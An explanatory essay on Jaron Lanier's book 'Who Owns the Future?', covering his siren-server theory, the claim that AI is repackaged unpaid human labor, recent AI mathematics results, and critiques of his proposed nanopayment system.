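# Jaron Lanier's "Who Owns the Future?": siren servers and AI as hidden human labor

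## How does Lanier say large computer networks take wealth from the people who use them?

*Who Owns the Future?* (2013) is a book by the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier about who earns money from digital information. Lanier argues that the owners of the largest networked computers grow rich from data that ordinary people supply for free, and that middle-class jobs are disappearing as a result. He regards what is called artificial intelligence as largely the work of those same people. He proposes an economy in which people receive a small payment whenever someone uses information that came from them.

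Lanier popularized the term "virtual reality" in the early 1980s and founded a company, VPL Research, to develop it. He joined Microsoft in 2006 and later moved to its research arm, according to a biography published with his Knowledge at Wharton interview. He is also a musician. In Salon's interview *Jaron Lanier*, he recalled helping start the campaign for free music online, then giving it up after seeing that the musicians he knew were worse off.

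The book is an odd mixture of economics, memoir and invention. Lanier calls it "speculative advocacy" (quoted by Hugues in *Jaron Lanier and the Case for Moonshot Thinking*), and he admits in the Directors Guild of America publication DGA (2013) that he makes "no claims to be an economist". He saw some of these industries from the inside and draws much of his evidence from consulting jobs and conversations, but he rarely measures anything.

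### The siren server

Lanier calls a dominant computer operation of this kind a siren server, after the Sirens in Homer whose song drew sailors to their deaths. The book gives it three traits: narcissism, "hyperamplified risk aversion" and "extreme information asymmetry". Information asymmetry means that the operator knows far more about the people it deals with than they know about it. Risk aversion here is the habit of keeping the gains from a transaction and leaving the risks to others. Narcissism means failing to see where the value comes from. In a passage from chapter 22, reprinted in Dyson and Lanier's *Share the Digital Wealth*, Lanier complains of investors who will value a company that accumulates data about people at tens of billions of dollars, yet cannot imagine that the people themselves have any value.

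People produce data when they post pictures, search, shop or pass a camera, and the network's operator usually pays nothing for it. The operator analyzes the data with bigger computers and better technical staff than anyone else can afford. It keeps the results secret, because a trading scheme or pricing model that everyone could copy would soon stop making money. The operator can then set prices, choose customers or place advertisements using a view of the whole market, while everyone else sees only part of it. It also passes risk, often through license agreements that nobody reads, "to whoever suffers lesser computation resources", in a line of Lanier's that Lucas quotes in *Xanadu as Phalanstery*.

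Amazon is the simplest case. In an interview with Been (2013), *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments*, Lanier explained that the company tracks other sellers' prices, including those of small independent shops, so that nobody can undersell it. If a shop gives a book away, Amazon does too, and the shop has paid for a promotion that gained it no customers. Before the network existed, prices were harder to compare, which gave the shop some protection that Lanier calls "locality". In *Jaron Lanier's Strange Fantasy*, the technology policy researcher Jerry Brito (2013) reasonably objects that Lanier leaves out the many small booksellers who now reach distant buyers through Amazon. Lanier offers no figures on whether small shops gained more from this national market than they lost in local advantage.

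Insurance is a clearer example of the transfer of risk. In an invented case, ninety of a hundred people will each need $1,000 of medical care this year, and the other ten will each need $50,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone $5,900 to break even. An insurer with enough data to identify the ninety can turn the other ten away, charge $1,500 and keep $500 from each customer. The company now looks very well run, but the ten still need $500,000 of care, and they, their hospitals or taxpayers must pay for it.

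Lanier, who consulted for some of the largest American insurers as they adopted these methods, compares the scheme to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's "demon", an imaginary doorkeeper that sorts hot molecules from cold ones and so seems to get energy for nothing. In reality the sorting uses energy, just as an insurer's sorting leaves costs for others to bear.

In Lanier's account, a network can take wealth from its users without bad intentions. He counts Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, as a siren server even though he thinks it "as modest and ethical as it can be" and credits it with passing up chances to spy on its users. Craigslist made it easier for people to sell a sofa, but it also took away the paid classifieds that had supported local newspapers. Lanier told Been that some other computer would have done this if Craigslist had not. He told Knowledge at Wharton that Google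 also began with no plan to profit from everyone's personal information and came upon the possibility as it grew.

### How a server keeps its position

Lanier divides network effects, the tendency of a service to become more useful as more people join it, into "rewarding" and "punishing" effects. A siren server gains its position through rewarding effects, because people want to join a site their friends already use, and keeps it through punishing effects, which make leaving difficult.

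His best example is Google's advertising auction, which he described two years before the book in *The Local-Global Flip, or, "The Lanier Effect"* (Lanier, 2011), an interview for the website Edge. A business that stops bidding for its keyword loses the place to its closest competitor, so it keeps bidding whether or not the advertisement earns its cost. On Facebook the penalty is social, because people who stop tending their profiles fear that others will shape their reputations for them. Lanier calls this cycle "blackmail-like".

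This kind of success leads to what Lanier calls the local-global flip. A small company can push costs onto its surroundings because they are vast enough to absorb them, but a company that grows until it makes up its own surroundings can no longer do this. His main example is Walmart, where he had also consulted. By coordinating its suppliers through a computer network, the retailer lowered prices and, in Lanier's telling, also reduced the job prospects of its own shoppers. Eventually those customers had less to spend, and more upmarket chains such as Target began to do better. Banks made the same mistake with mortgage securities. They sold the risk to the rest of the financial system, but they were themselves that system, so they remained exposed to the risk.

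At that size, Lanier writes, the operator stops being one player in a market and becomes a central planner, making a central planner's mistakes. He is not hostile to Walmart, which he credits with helping to turn China into a peaceful trading partner, and he told Edge that his criticisms applied to parts of Microsoft too. But he doesn't say how large an operator must be for the flip to happen, or how long the damage should take to come back to the operator. The financial crisis of 2008 fits the pattern well, but a siren server that stays profitable for decades could also fit, since the damage may still be to come. This makes the idea better at explaining past failures than at predicting new ones.

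### Bell curves, stars and levees

Lanier's deeper worry is about the middle class. Markets need customers, and democracy, he thinks, needs a majority whose combined spending can outweigh that of the rich. Both depend on what he calls a bell curve, in which most people have middling amounts of money and few have very little or a great deal. The alternative is a star system, where a handful of winners take nearly everything. He described its shape to Knowledge at Wharton as "a high tower plus a long tail connected by an emaciated neck". A star system also magnifies luck. Two singers may differ by very little, but if only one of them can have the hit, a small accident decides who becomes rich. (Actual incomes have never followed a true bell curve, even in equal countries, so the phrase is best read as shorthand for a broad middle.)

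Lanier thinks a network's design helps determine whether it produces a few stars or a middle class. A network produces stars when it sends everyone through one hub, where they compete for the same attention. He expects a network in which people deal with each other directly to produce a middle class. He has theoretical reasons for this but no working example on the scale of a whole economy.

Lanier uses the word "levee" for the kind of protection the middle class needed for most of the twentieth century. Examples include unions, academic tenure, copyright, pensions, cosmetology licenses and the medallions that limit the number of taxis in a city. In a talk he gave while writing the book, which Beyerstein reported in *Jaron Lanier vs. Cyberplutocracy*, he called levees concessions to biology. People fall ill, grow old and take time off to raise children, and a levee spares them from having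 to earn their living afresh each day. Lanier claims only that levees protected people. He acknowledges that organized crime infiltrated some unions, and he considers some medallion systems thoroughly corrupt.

Computer networks weaken levees, as when file copying undermined copyright. Uber let anybody with a car compete with licensed drivers, and the drivers then bid down one another's earnings while the owner of the central computer prospered. As Brito summarizes the argument, political support for levees is also weak, because the rich see them as obstacles to efficiency and ordinary people without a levee resent those who have one.

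Lanier thinks that musicians and journalists were the first to be affected, and that nurses, lawyers and drivers will follow. He looked for musicians who made a good living by reaching listeners online without a record label, because many writers on technology assumed there were thousands. He told Salon that he could find about 50 in hip-hop, where the practice was most common, and a "low number of hundreds" in all of American music. He also said that even a YouTube star with a billion views was making perhaps $250,000 a year. His count was informal and nobody could repeat it, but it is one of the few places where he tried to test the optimists' claim against actual people. In journalism, similarly, bloggers gained readers and reputation, but most of the advertising money went to the companies that routed readers to them.

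Lanier's broadest economic conclusion is that unpaid value shrinks the economy. In a passage from the book's introduction, published by Gizmodo as *Jaron Lanier wants you to get money for your Instagram photos*, he describes ordinary users' contributions as value moved "off the books". People who paid to have film developed were paying a small part of a worker's wage, which the worker then spent elsewhere. People who post pictures today, and the friends who comment on them, still add something useful to a network, but no one earns a wage as a result. As software spreads through transport, medicine and manufacturing, more activity goes unrecorded in this way. People who earn less then become less willing to pay for information themselves. In a talk two years after the book, covered in Shorenstein Center's *Jaron Lanier* (2015), he called it "ridiculous" to expect payment from people who aren't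 being paid.

The argument treats the economy that statisticians record and the benefits that people enjoy as the same thing. A free service can make its users better off while adding little to national income, so people aren't necessarily worse off when the recorded economy shrinks. Lanier answers that reputation and convenience don't pay the rent or support anyone through an illness. He also denies that lower prices make up for lost wages, because saving money is as good as earning it only for people who already have enough. That reply is sensible, but it makes his argument depend on lost wages, and he never estimates how much free data lowers wages.

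### Kodak and Instagram

The book's best-known example compares two photography companies, Kodak and Instagram. At its height, Kodak employed more than 140,000 people and was worth $28 billion, or about $200,000 per employee. Instagram employed 13 people when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012, or roughly $77 million per employee. If Instagram had employed as many people per dollar of company value as Kodak, it would have had about 5,000 employees.

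Lanier's comparison does show that much of the price Facebook paid was for Instagram's users, rather than its thirteen employees. Those millions of users had filled the service with pictures and would keep coming back for each other's, but none of them received a share of the price. It is less clear that any one user's share would have been large. Brito divides the purchase price among the users and gets $28 each.

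The comparison is poor evidence about jobs. It sets a mature manufacturer at its peak beside a start-up less than two years old, whose purchase price reflected expected future profits. Lobato (2013), in *Elegy for the internet*, observes that Kodak sold hardware and services while Instagram was a software intermediary, and suggests that Kodak's good jobs may have moved to phone makers and IT maintenance firms. There might even be more of them now. An Instagram user in 2012 needed a phone, a mobile network and a data center, and Instagram's thirteen employees don't include the people who built and ran those things. Lanier doesn't attempt a fair test, which would count paid work across the whole business of taking and sharing pictures, before and after.

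Kodak's decline has other explanations. A combative blog post, emptywheel's *The Internet Didn’t Kill the Middle Class; Laxity and Apathy Did* (2013), blames the company for clinging to film instead of looking for its own Instagram, and blames American trade and labor policy for the wider loss of manufacturing work.

### Did the networks do it?

The sociologist Gina Neff broadened the objection about timing in CITP Blog's *Who Owns the Future?*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kodak and IBM had once offered stable careers with some of the best benefits in America, but their layoffs began before the commercial web existed. Neff had studied the young graduates who joined internet start-ups in the 1990s and found that they took those risky jobs because safer ones were already disappearing. On her account, the dot-com boom was a response to insecurity, which had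 political and economic causes: weakened unions, a generation of layoffs and a rhetoric of self-reliance that she traces to Ronald Reagan. Neff said she had not yet read the whole book and might be missing the subtlety of its argument.

She overlooked that Lanier's "digital networking" includes the systems of banks and intelligence agencies as well as the internet. His early examples, Walmart's supply chain and computerized finance, do not depend on social media or search engines. He also told Edge that the rise of India, China and Brazil and the limits to growth were factors. So an insecure labor market before the web does not refute his argument.

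But under the wider definition, a siren server can be a retailer, a bank, an insurer, a spy agency or a political campaign. Nearly any large organization of the past forty years then qualifies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of networks from that of globalization or deregulation. Lucas, who is more sympathetic to the book than Brito, calls this "conceptual overstretch". Lanier is also inconsistent about the dates. In the Salon interview he puts the break at the turn of the century, when Google began to give information services away and make its money from advertising, and Neff's chronology is a strong objection to that version.

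Brito disputes the idea that lost jobs make a society poorer. He cites figures from the economist Don Boudreaux showing that agriculture employed 90 percent of the population at its height and now employs about one percent of the workforce. People are much richer, and the other 89 percent are not unemployed. Brito argues that wealth comes from doing more with less, and that a job that creates no wealth is a cost.

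Lanier accepts that new work appears as old work disappears, but he questions whether anyone pays for it. He told Salon that driving a truck was far more pleasant than managing horses, and that society could have decided such easy work didn't deserve a wage. It chose to pay drivers anyway, which he sees as a social contract. He thinks the internet broke that contract. In an extract quoted by Dice's *An Internet Pioneer Is Worried About the Future* (2013), he says, "We’ve decided not to pay most people for performing the new roles".

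The history here is doubtful. Trucking companies paid drivers because few people will haul freight across a country for nothing. Millions will share photographs for nothing, and Brito takes their willingness as a sign that they already get something worthwhile in return. Lanier's better answer is that users who must accept a company's terms or stay off the network cannot negotiate, so their acceptance is little evidence of what their data is worth. Neither man settles the matter. The farming example shows that an economy can replace nearly all its jobs over several generations, which is a serious problem for any prediction of permanent unemployment but less comfort to the people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

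Recent American figures look more like Lanier's forecast than those of 2013 did. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group. *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026) describes RAISE US as a nonprofit, backed by large companies and philanthropies, that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million (4.5 percent) fewer than the 33.4 million that the 2005–2019 trend would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, and the missing workers are mostly people employers never hired. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, that share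 hardly changed.

Lanier expected this kind of damage to educated, middle-class work, and the pattern in entry-level postings gives some reason to suspect AI. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. For the weak market of 2025, Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* adds tariffs and a growing number of graduates. Brito's side can point to the 4.4 million jobs that the rest of the economy gained while white-collar work shrank. It can also cite *Workforce in motion*, by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey, which forecasts that the country could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. *Workforce in motion* also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no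 retraining.

These numbers measure the outcome, but Lanier also claims a specific cause. He argues that companies can do without the workers because they have the workers' data and paid nothing for it. Even if AI explained all 1.5 million missing jobs, that would show that automation can displace office workers, which Brito never denied. Lanier's argument also requires that the systems now doing the work got their abilities from what people like those workers wrote, translated and recorded, and that payment for this material would be large enough to replace a salary.

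## Is artificial intelligence the unpaid work of other people?

Lanier's main evidence that AI gets its abilities from unpaid people is machine translation. When he wrote the book, the leading services relied on statistics and used few rules of grammar. They learned from parallel corpora, which are large collections of texts paired with human translations. The proceedings of the European Parliament were a popular source because its staff had translated them into many languages and anyone could copy them. Companies added whatever bilingual pages they could find on the web.

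### How a translation program worked in 2013

A phrase-based system, the standard design of the time, lined up each sentence in the corpus with its human translation, then estimated from many examples which words corresponded. It used these word matches to build a phrase table, which listed short runs of words, the translations people had given them, and how often people had chosen each translation.

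Suppose, with invented counts, that a user entered the Spanish sentence "La casa verde es muy cara". The program split it into phrases it had seen before. "La casa verde" occurred 40 times in the corpus, and translators had written "the green house" in 30 of those places, so that option got a probability of 0.75. "Es muy cara" occurred 100 times, and translators had written "is very expensive" 60 times and "is very dear" 15 times. Multiplying the probabilities gave 0.45 for "the green house is very expensive" and about 0.11 for the version with "dear". The program then adjusted these scores using statistics from ordinary English text, which favored fluent wording and natural word order, and printed the sentence with the highest total.

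Quite possibly nobody had translated that whole sentence before, but people had translated both halves. Lanier told Jewell (2016), in *Digital pioneer, Jaron Lanier, on the dangers of “free” online culture*, that automatic translations are "mash-ups of real-life translations", and that companies collect new examples millions of times a day to keep up with current events and slang. In a radio interview the next year, WYSO's *Software's Power To Replace Humans*, he concluded that human translators are "not actually obsolete". In his view, companies still use their work and merely pretend that the translators are gone. He thinks the companies should pay them, and told Jewell that some might call the present arrangement fraud.

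Many of the translators whose work is in these collections earned a salary for the original translations, so Lanier's complaint is about the second use. New slang does require new examples, but most of a language stays the same from one year to the next. A program with last year's corpus would still have translated the sentence about the green house well.

Lanier saw IBM's Watson in the same way, in line with the book's maxim that digital information is "people in disguise". Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a store of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts for candidate answers, then scoring the evidence for each. Lanier thought IBM would have given the public a more accurate idea of the program by presenting it as a better kind of search engine. A search engine shows people whose page they are reading, but a machine that presents answers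 as its own leaves out the writers.

This account combines three claims that need separate tests:

- AI could not exist without human data.
- Every output recombines the work of people whom one could, in principle, identify.
- Companies therefore owe those people a payment for each use.

The claims about human data and recombination are both true of the phrase-based translation system. Without the corpus, its phrase table would have been empty, and an engineer could have stored the source of every entry. But even here each person's contribution was tiny. Thirty passages support "the green house" and sixty support "is very expensive", and any other competent translator would have done the same work.

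### What changed after the phrase table

Google began switching its translation service to neural networks in 2016. During training, a neural network predicts the next word of a human translation, and an algorithm slightly adjusts millions of numerical weights to make the right word more likely. After enough repetitions, the program can translate without consulting the corpus, and no entry records who translated "es muy cara". Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are trained in much the same way on text of every kind. They can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appeared many times in their training data, but most of their sentences draw very slightly on each of an enormous number of texts.

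Developers then found ways to train with fewer human examples. One is synthetic data, text that a model generates for training. In translation, a program can turn ordinary English pages into rough Spanish and then learn from the pairs. Another is reinforcement learning against automatic checks. A model attempts a problem many times, a separate program tests each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. The test might be whether code runs correctly or whether a proof checker accepts an argument, so nobody has to write the answer first. Both methods usually begin with a model that has already learned from human writing.

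People also do much work on AI that Lanier's translation example leaves out. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2025) describes workers on online platforms who label images, filter data and assess what algorithms produce, often for very little money. Others do this work without knowing it, as when they pick out objects in photographs to prove to a website that they are human. This supports Lanier's view that AI depends on people, but some of these workers are paid, so their complaint is about wages and conditions.

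Lanier has changed his argument very little in response to the new technology. In January 2023 he wrote in Tablet magazine that "there is no AI", only a new kind of social collaboration that computers make possible. That April he published "There Is No A.I." in The New Yorker. In a passage reproduced in *Think of AI as a tool*, he compares OpenAI's GPT-4 to a much larger Wikipedia, "mashed together using statistics". He made the case again on the StarTalk podcast. Pangambam S (2026) posted the transcript in May as *There Is No AI Really (It’s Just People)*. By then Lanier's title at Microsoft was Prime Unifying Scientist, and an agreement with the company let him criticize it in public.

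Lanier objects to treating the programs as creatures, though he doesn't call them useless. Part of his reason is economic. In an earlier conversation for Edge, he compared AI to a religion whose followers believe they are building pyramids for a god when the benefits go to the priests. Translators whose work goes into the corpora are likewise "helping the AI", while the money goes to whoever runs the computers.

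Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, a July column about the StarTalk interview, thought Lanier's ideas had become more prescient over time. Developments in mathematics over the next few months made one of those ideas much harder to defend.

### Can a mash-up prove a theorem?

Open problems are a good test of the claim about recombination, because nobody has written down their solutions. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder wrote that AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving such problems. Within a few months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. A few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably.

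Some of the earlier successes resembled Lanier's description. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and AI tools had helped settle around 100 of them by February 2026, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). At first the tools mainly found existing solutions to similar problems, which the article calls a "souped-up literature search".

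Literature search cannot account for the 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI then released on October 6. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 percent. A counterexample is a single case that refutes a general statement, and a computer can sometimes find one by trying many possibilities. Most of the others were general proofs, which must cover every case.

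Then, on November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running the whole proof through Lean's own checker and a second, independently written one, neither of which found an error.

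The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote of "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October results. Leech and colleagues were more reserved about the most celebrated one, a partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis. That paper proves a new technical tool, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The November proof also builds on earlier work, adapting an approach that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler, related problem. Alpöge chose the starting point, and Claude then outpaced him on much of the technical work. Williams notes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

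The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized his own work in the October papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he described a favorite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended. The trick and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he said, could hardly be further apart. Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative."

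His example partly supports Lanier, since it shows that people can sometimes trace a machine's idea to its human source. But nobody had supplied the valuable part, which was the discovery that the trick worked on those two problems. Mathematicians have always built proofs from other people's methods. If "recombination" includes this kind of discovery, the claim is also true of human mathematicians and no longer supports the conclusion that there is no AI.

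The claim that AI depends on human data is better supported. People wrote the theorems the models learned from, and Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof includes a census of the published results the proof uses. People also chose the questions. Erdős often stated his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible reading of each for a public list. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) worries that AI is now using up good problems in a "non-renewable fashion". He explains that anyone can invent an open problem but few are worth solving, and compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean.

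Lanier argued that translation services would always need fresh human examples. A system that can check its own proofs may need far fewer, because it can train on the proofs it has verified. But no automatic test can establish what a new slang word means to the people who use it. So I expect the dependence on fresh human data to shrink where a machine can judge the answer and to last longest where only people can.

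### Does learning from people create a debt?

Even if every output recombined identifiable work, it would not follow that companies owe anyone a payment for each use. That conclusion needs a moral premise, such as the principle that people deserve a share whenever others profit from what they made. Only some parts of the economy follow this principle. A songwriter earns a royalty when a radio station plays the song, but a carpenter who sells a table to a restaurant gets nothing more each time a customer sits at it.

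Human translators are an awkward case for the principle. They learn from teachers, dictionaries and other people's translations, and they don't pay their predecessors for every phrase they reuse. A defender of Lanier can reply that a human learner takes years and then serves a few clients, while a company copies millions of translations at once and sells the result in competition with the people who wrote them. That difference is a good reason to share the gains, but a tax or a public fund would also share them, so it is not specifically an argument for royalties.

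Mathematicians are now having a version of this dispute. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, sees a "basic financial injustice" in OpenAI's valuable models having learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made freely available. His complaint is understandable, although the purpose of open access was to let anyone learn from the work without paying. It is just as hard to decide who deserves credit. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) first likened Alpöge to someone who had found a book containing the proof and taken it off a shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison left out Alpöge's agency and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement.

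Lanier's second reason for paying people for their contributions doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. He told Jewell that it could prevent an employment crisis. But if the aim is to support people who lose their jobs, the payments may miss them, because they may not be the people who supplied the data.

### The cabdriver objection

The critic Evgeny Morozov argued in a review for The Washington Post that self-driving cars may put cabdrivers out of work, but it is hard to see why those drivers should receive royalties unless they helped make the maps the cars use.

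When Been raised the objection, Lanier replied that streets keep changing. Potholes appear and traffic rules change, so somebody has to update the maps, perhaps a cyclist who notices a new pothole. He expected this information to become more valuable because only a few people would be in a position to report each change. He called the cabdrivers "irrelevant" because they would have to find other things to do.

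This reply concedes Morozov's point. It explains why somebody would still earn money from maps, but that person need not be a former driver. And if the system needed only a few reports, a high price for each one would not guarantee much income.

Today's robotaxis also work differently than Lanier expected. Waymo, the leading American operator, builds detailed maps with its own sensor-equipped vehicles. Its cars detect many changes to the road and share them with the rest of the fleet. Employees update the maps and send guidance to cars when the software can't resolve a situation. The company still needs people, but it can hire them in the ordinary way and has little need to buy pothole reports from cyclists.

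Morozov's premise is open to some doubt, though. According to Casilli, Uber has collected large amounts of data from its drivers and passengers, partly for use in autonomous vehicles, and photo puzzles on websites have helped improve Waymo's technology. Some drivers may well have contributed to their replacements. Many people who have never driven a cab also contributed, and an accurate royalty system would pay them too.

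### What has happened to translators

Translators should be Lanier's strongest case, because the profession that supplied the data is also the one at risk. The best evidence on their jobs comes from a 2025 study by Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of Oxford University. They compared Google Translate use and translators' employment across 695 local labor markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. For each additional percentage point that use rose in an area, growth in translators' employment was about 0.7 percentage points lower. They estimated a loss of roughly 28,000 jobs over the period.

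These are mostly jobs that were never created, so the profession could have kept growing. Comparing areas helps separate the effect of machine translation from national trends, but places that took up Google Translate quickly may have differed in other ways. The data also end soon after ChatGPT's release, too early to show much of the effect of language models.

A survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, is more recent but less rigorous. In January 2024, 36 percent of the translators who responded said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. Members chose whether to answer, and those who had lost work had more reason to.

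Both sources support Lanier's prediction that translators would suffer, but neither compares the people who lost work with the people whose translations trained the machines. A staff translator in Brussels could have supplied thousands of useful sentences and still have a secure job, while a freelancer who worked only on confidential contracts could have lost most of their clients without supplying any.

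## How would Lanier's payment system work, and what did reviewers object to?

Lanier wants to rebuild the internet so that it records where information came from. He takes the design from Ted Nelson, an American computing pioneer who coined the word "hypertext" and in the 1960s began planning a network called Xanadu. The web later popularized hypertext, but its designers left out the features that matter most to Lanier.

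On today's web, only the page that contains a link has a record of it. Xanadu's links would work in both directions, so authors would always know who was using their work. Xanadu would also do away with copying because, as Lucas explains, everyone on a network can reach the same authoritative version of a file. A writer who quoted a paragraph would display it from the original, with its author and context still attached. In his 2014 speech *High tech peace will need a new kind of humanism*, Lanier recalled that Nelson also suggested a small payment for each contribution.

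Lanier extends Nelson's plan to information that people produce without trying. Suppose a couple meet through a dating site and marry. The site's software uses what it learns from their match to pair other people. If one of those pairs marries, the first couple would receive a nanopayment.

The system would have to identify everyone, so Lanier would have governments issue each person an online identity. Supply and demand would help set prices, as would the value of a person's past contributions. In a line Brito quotes, Lanier also allows that prices "might be centrally regulated", which is awkward because he criticizes siren servers for turning into central planners. Setting prices would also be difficult. Digitopoly's *Paying for Data* (2019), written by an economist who had recently taken part in a music royalty dispute, points out that economists regularly argue about the right price even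 for music, where property rights are clear and collection agencies already exist.

Lanier says that keeping track of origins would make the internet "faster and more efficient", but Brito objects that he never explains how. Lucas offers a partial explanation, which is that Google would have less need to keep mapping the whole web if links ran both ways. But companies now store copies of popular pages close to their users so that the pages load faster. A practical version of Xanadu would probably have to allow those copies and keep track of them all. It would still miss anyone who put a paragraph into their own words.

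### One phrase and its royalties

The Spanish phrase "es muy cara" shows how the payments would add up. Sixty translators, including one we can call Ana, had translated it as "is very expensive". The amounts in this example are invented.

1. Ana publishes her translation under her verified identity, and the network records her as its source.
2. A translation company adds the passage to its corpus. Two-way links connect the entry in its phrase table to Ana and to the 59 other translators who made the same choice.
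3. A customer translates "La casa verde es muy cara" and pays a tenth of a cent. The company keeps $0.0004 for running the program, and the sentence's two phrases earn $0.0003 each.
4. The network divides the $0.0003 for "es muy cara" among sixty people, so Ana gets $0.000005.
5. If customers need the phrase 10,000 times a day, Ana earns five cents a day, or about $18 a year, for three words she translated once.

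A translator's income from a phrase is the number of uses times the price per use, divided by the number of people who supplied it. Common phrases are used more, but more translators have usually supplied them, so popularity doesn't necessarily make any one translator rich.

Lanier told Been that he was proposing a freelance economy in which people earn "not just income but also wealth". Ana's royalties would continue while she was ill or retired, whereas an ordinary freelancer's pay stops when the work stops. A few thousand such royalties would amount to a pension, and they would serve as a levee without requiring a union or a license. After her death they would pass to her heirs and gradually shrink, according to Lucas, and "risk pools" of limited size would let groups of people share their bad luck. The royalties would be less dependable than a pension, though, because Ana would lose them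 if the company switched to someone else's translation or built a program that no longer consulted the corpus.

People who use information would pay the people who supplied it directly, to avoid the star system that Lanier expects from a central hub. Companies could charge only for what they added. Instagram, for instance, could sell special effects for pictures but not charge for connecting friends. Lanier thinks many services that act only as gatekeepers would fail, and should.

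Lanier bases his hope for a middle class partly on social networks, where he sees a "middle-class distribution of interest". Interest may be spread that way among friends, since most people have a few who care about their holiday pictures, but a small number of accounts have enormous audiences. If payments follow use, those accounts will collect much of the money whether or not it goes through a hub.

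It isn't always clear who should pay, either. Been asked Lanier who would get the money if Been shared a New York Times article on Twitter. Lanier answered that payments would be person-to-person but didn't say who would pay whom. Brito points out that a retweet often helps the original author, so perhaps the author should pay for it.

### Charging for surveillance

Governments would have to pay too. Lanier told Been that if a street camera films someone and software identifies them, the government owes that person money. An agency that now collects everything because collection is cheap would have to decide which data was worth buying. In a Scientific American article that the Santa Fe Institute quotes, he suggested that "principles of commercial equity" might resolve privacy dilemmas that otherwise have no clear answer. He was studying the effects of such charges with the economist W. Brian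 Arthur.

A rough calculation gives some support to the idea that even a tiny charge for data could discourage mass surveillance while leaving targeted surveillance affordable. A single item of web-browsing history routinely sells for about $0.0005, according to the American Economic Association. At that price, an agency that gathered 1,000 items a day on one suspect would owe 50 cents a day, a negligible amount for any police force. If it gathered as much on 340 million Americans, it would owe about $62 billion a year.

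But the agency would be paying people with their own taxes. It would also have to identify every passerby to pay them, including those it would otherwise have ignored. And people who needed the money would have a reason to accept more surveillance, which would weaken the protection for the poor in particular.

### Would the payments be large enough?

Brito's figure of $28 per Instagram user is the best-known objection to the scheme. Facebook paid $1 billion, and Brito's result implies about 36 million users:

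$1,000,000,000 ÷ 36,000,000 ≈ $28

This is a single payment for all the profit Facebook expected to make from those users. Invested at 5 percent, $28 yields $1.40 a year.

Lanier answers that nobody would live on Instagram alone. He expects people to collect royalties on "tens of thousands of little contributions" over a lifetime. For twenty thousand contributions to bring in $28,000 a year, a modest salary, each would have to earn $1.40, which is the return on everything an average user had done on Instagram. Instagram became far more valuable after the sale, but it also had far more users to share the value.

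Market prices for data are also discouraging. The American Economic Association describes a study in Spain in which web users would sell information about their presence on a website for about $10 on average. At $0.0005 an item, they would have to sell 20,000 items of browsing history to earn $10. A regulator could set higher prices, but Brito expects people would then use less.

Lanier thinks today's prices are too low because so much value stays off the books. Twitter's defenders used to excuse its small revenue by pointing to the value it created for its users, and Lanier replies that this value should be part of the economy. The New Inquiry's *Enjoy the Rules*, a sympathetic review, agrees that the value is real but doubts that it could replace car industry wages. "The math is everything," the reviewer writes, and Lanier doesn't do it. People may also refuse to pay much for something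 they value highly, especially when they have always had it for free.

### Where would the growth come from?

Lanier says the payments would make the whole economy grow, so that people could afford to pay for information as well as sell it. Hugues asks how, since users who received a fair price for building Facebook would presumably have to spend about as much to use it. A hundred people who each pay $10 and receive $10 are no richer, although $1,000 has changed hands.

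Lanier could answer Hugues in three ways. Recording work that people now do for free would raise national income on paper, but it wouldn't produce anything new. Moving money from a siren server's owners to ordinary users could increase spending, because people with less money spend more of what they get. That would help in a slump, but it is redistribution, which a tax could also achieve. Payment might also lead people to supply information that they now keep to themselves or don't record, such as a nurse's notes on what calms frightened patients. This would be real growth, and it is Lanier's best answer. Its size depends on how much useful information people are holding back for lack of payment, which Lanier doesn't estimate.

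Brito objects that users already get free services in exchange for their data. He adds that explicit payment exists where it makes sense, as on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small amounts for small tasks.

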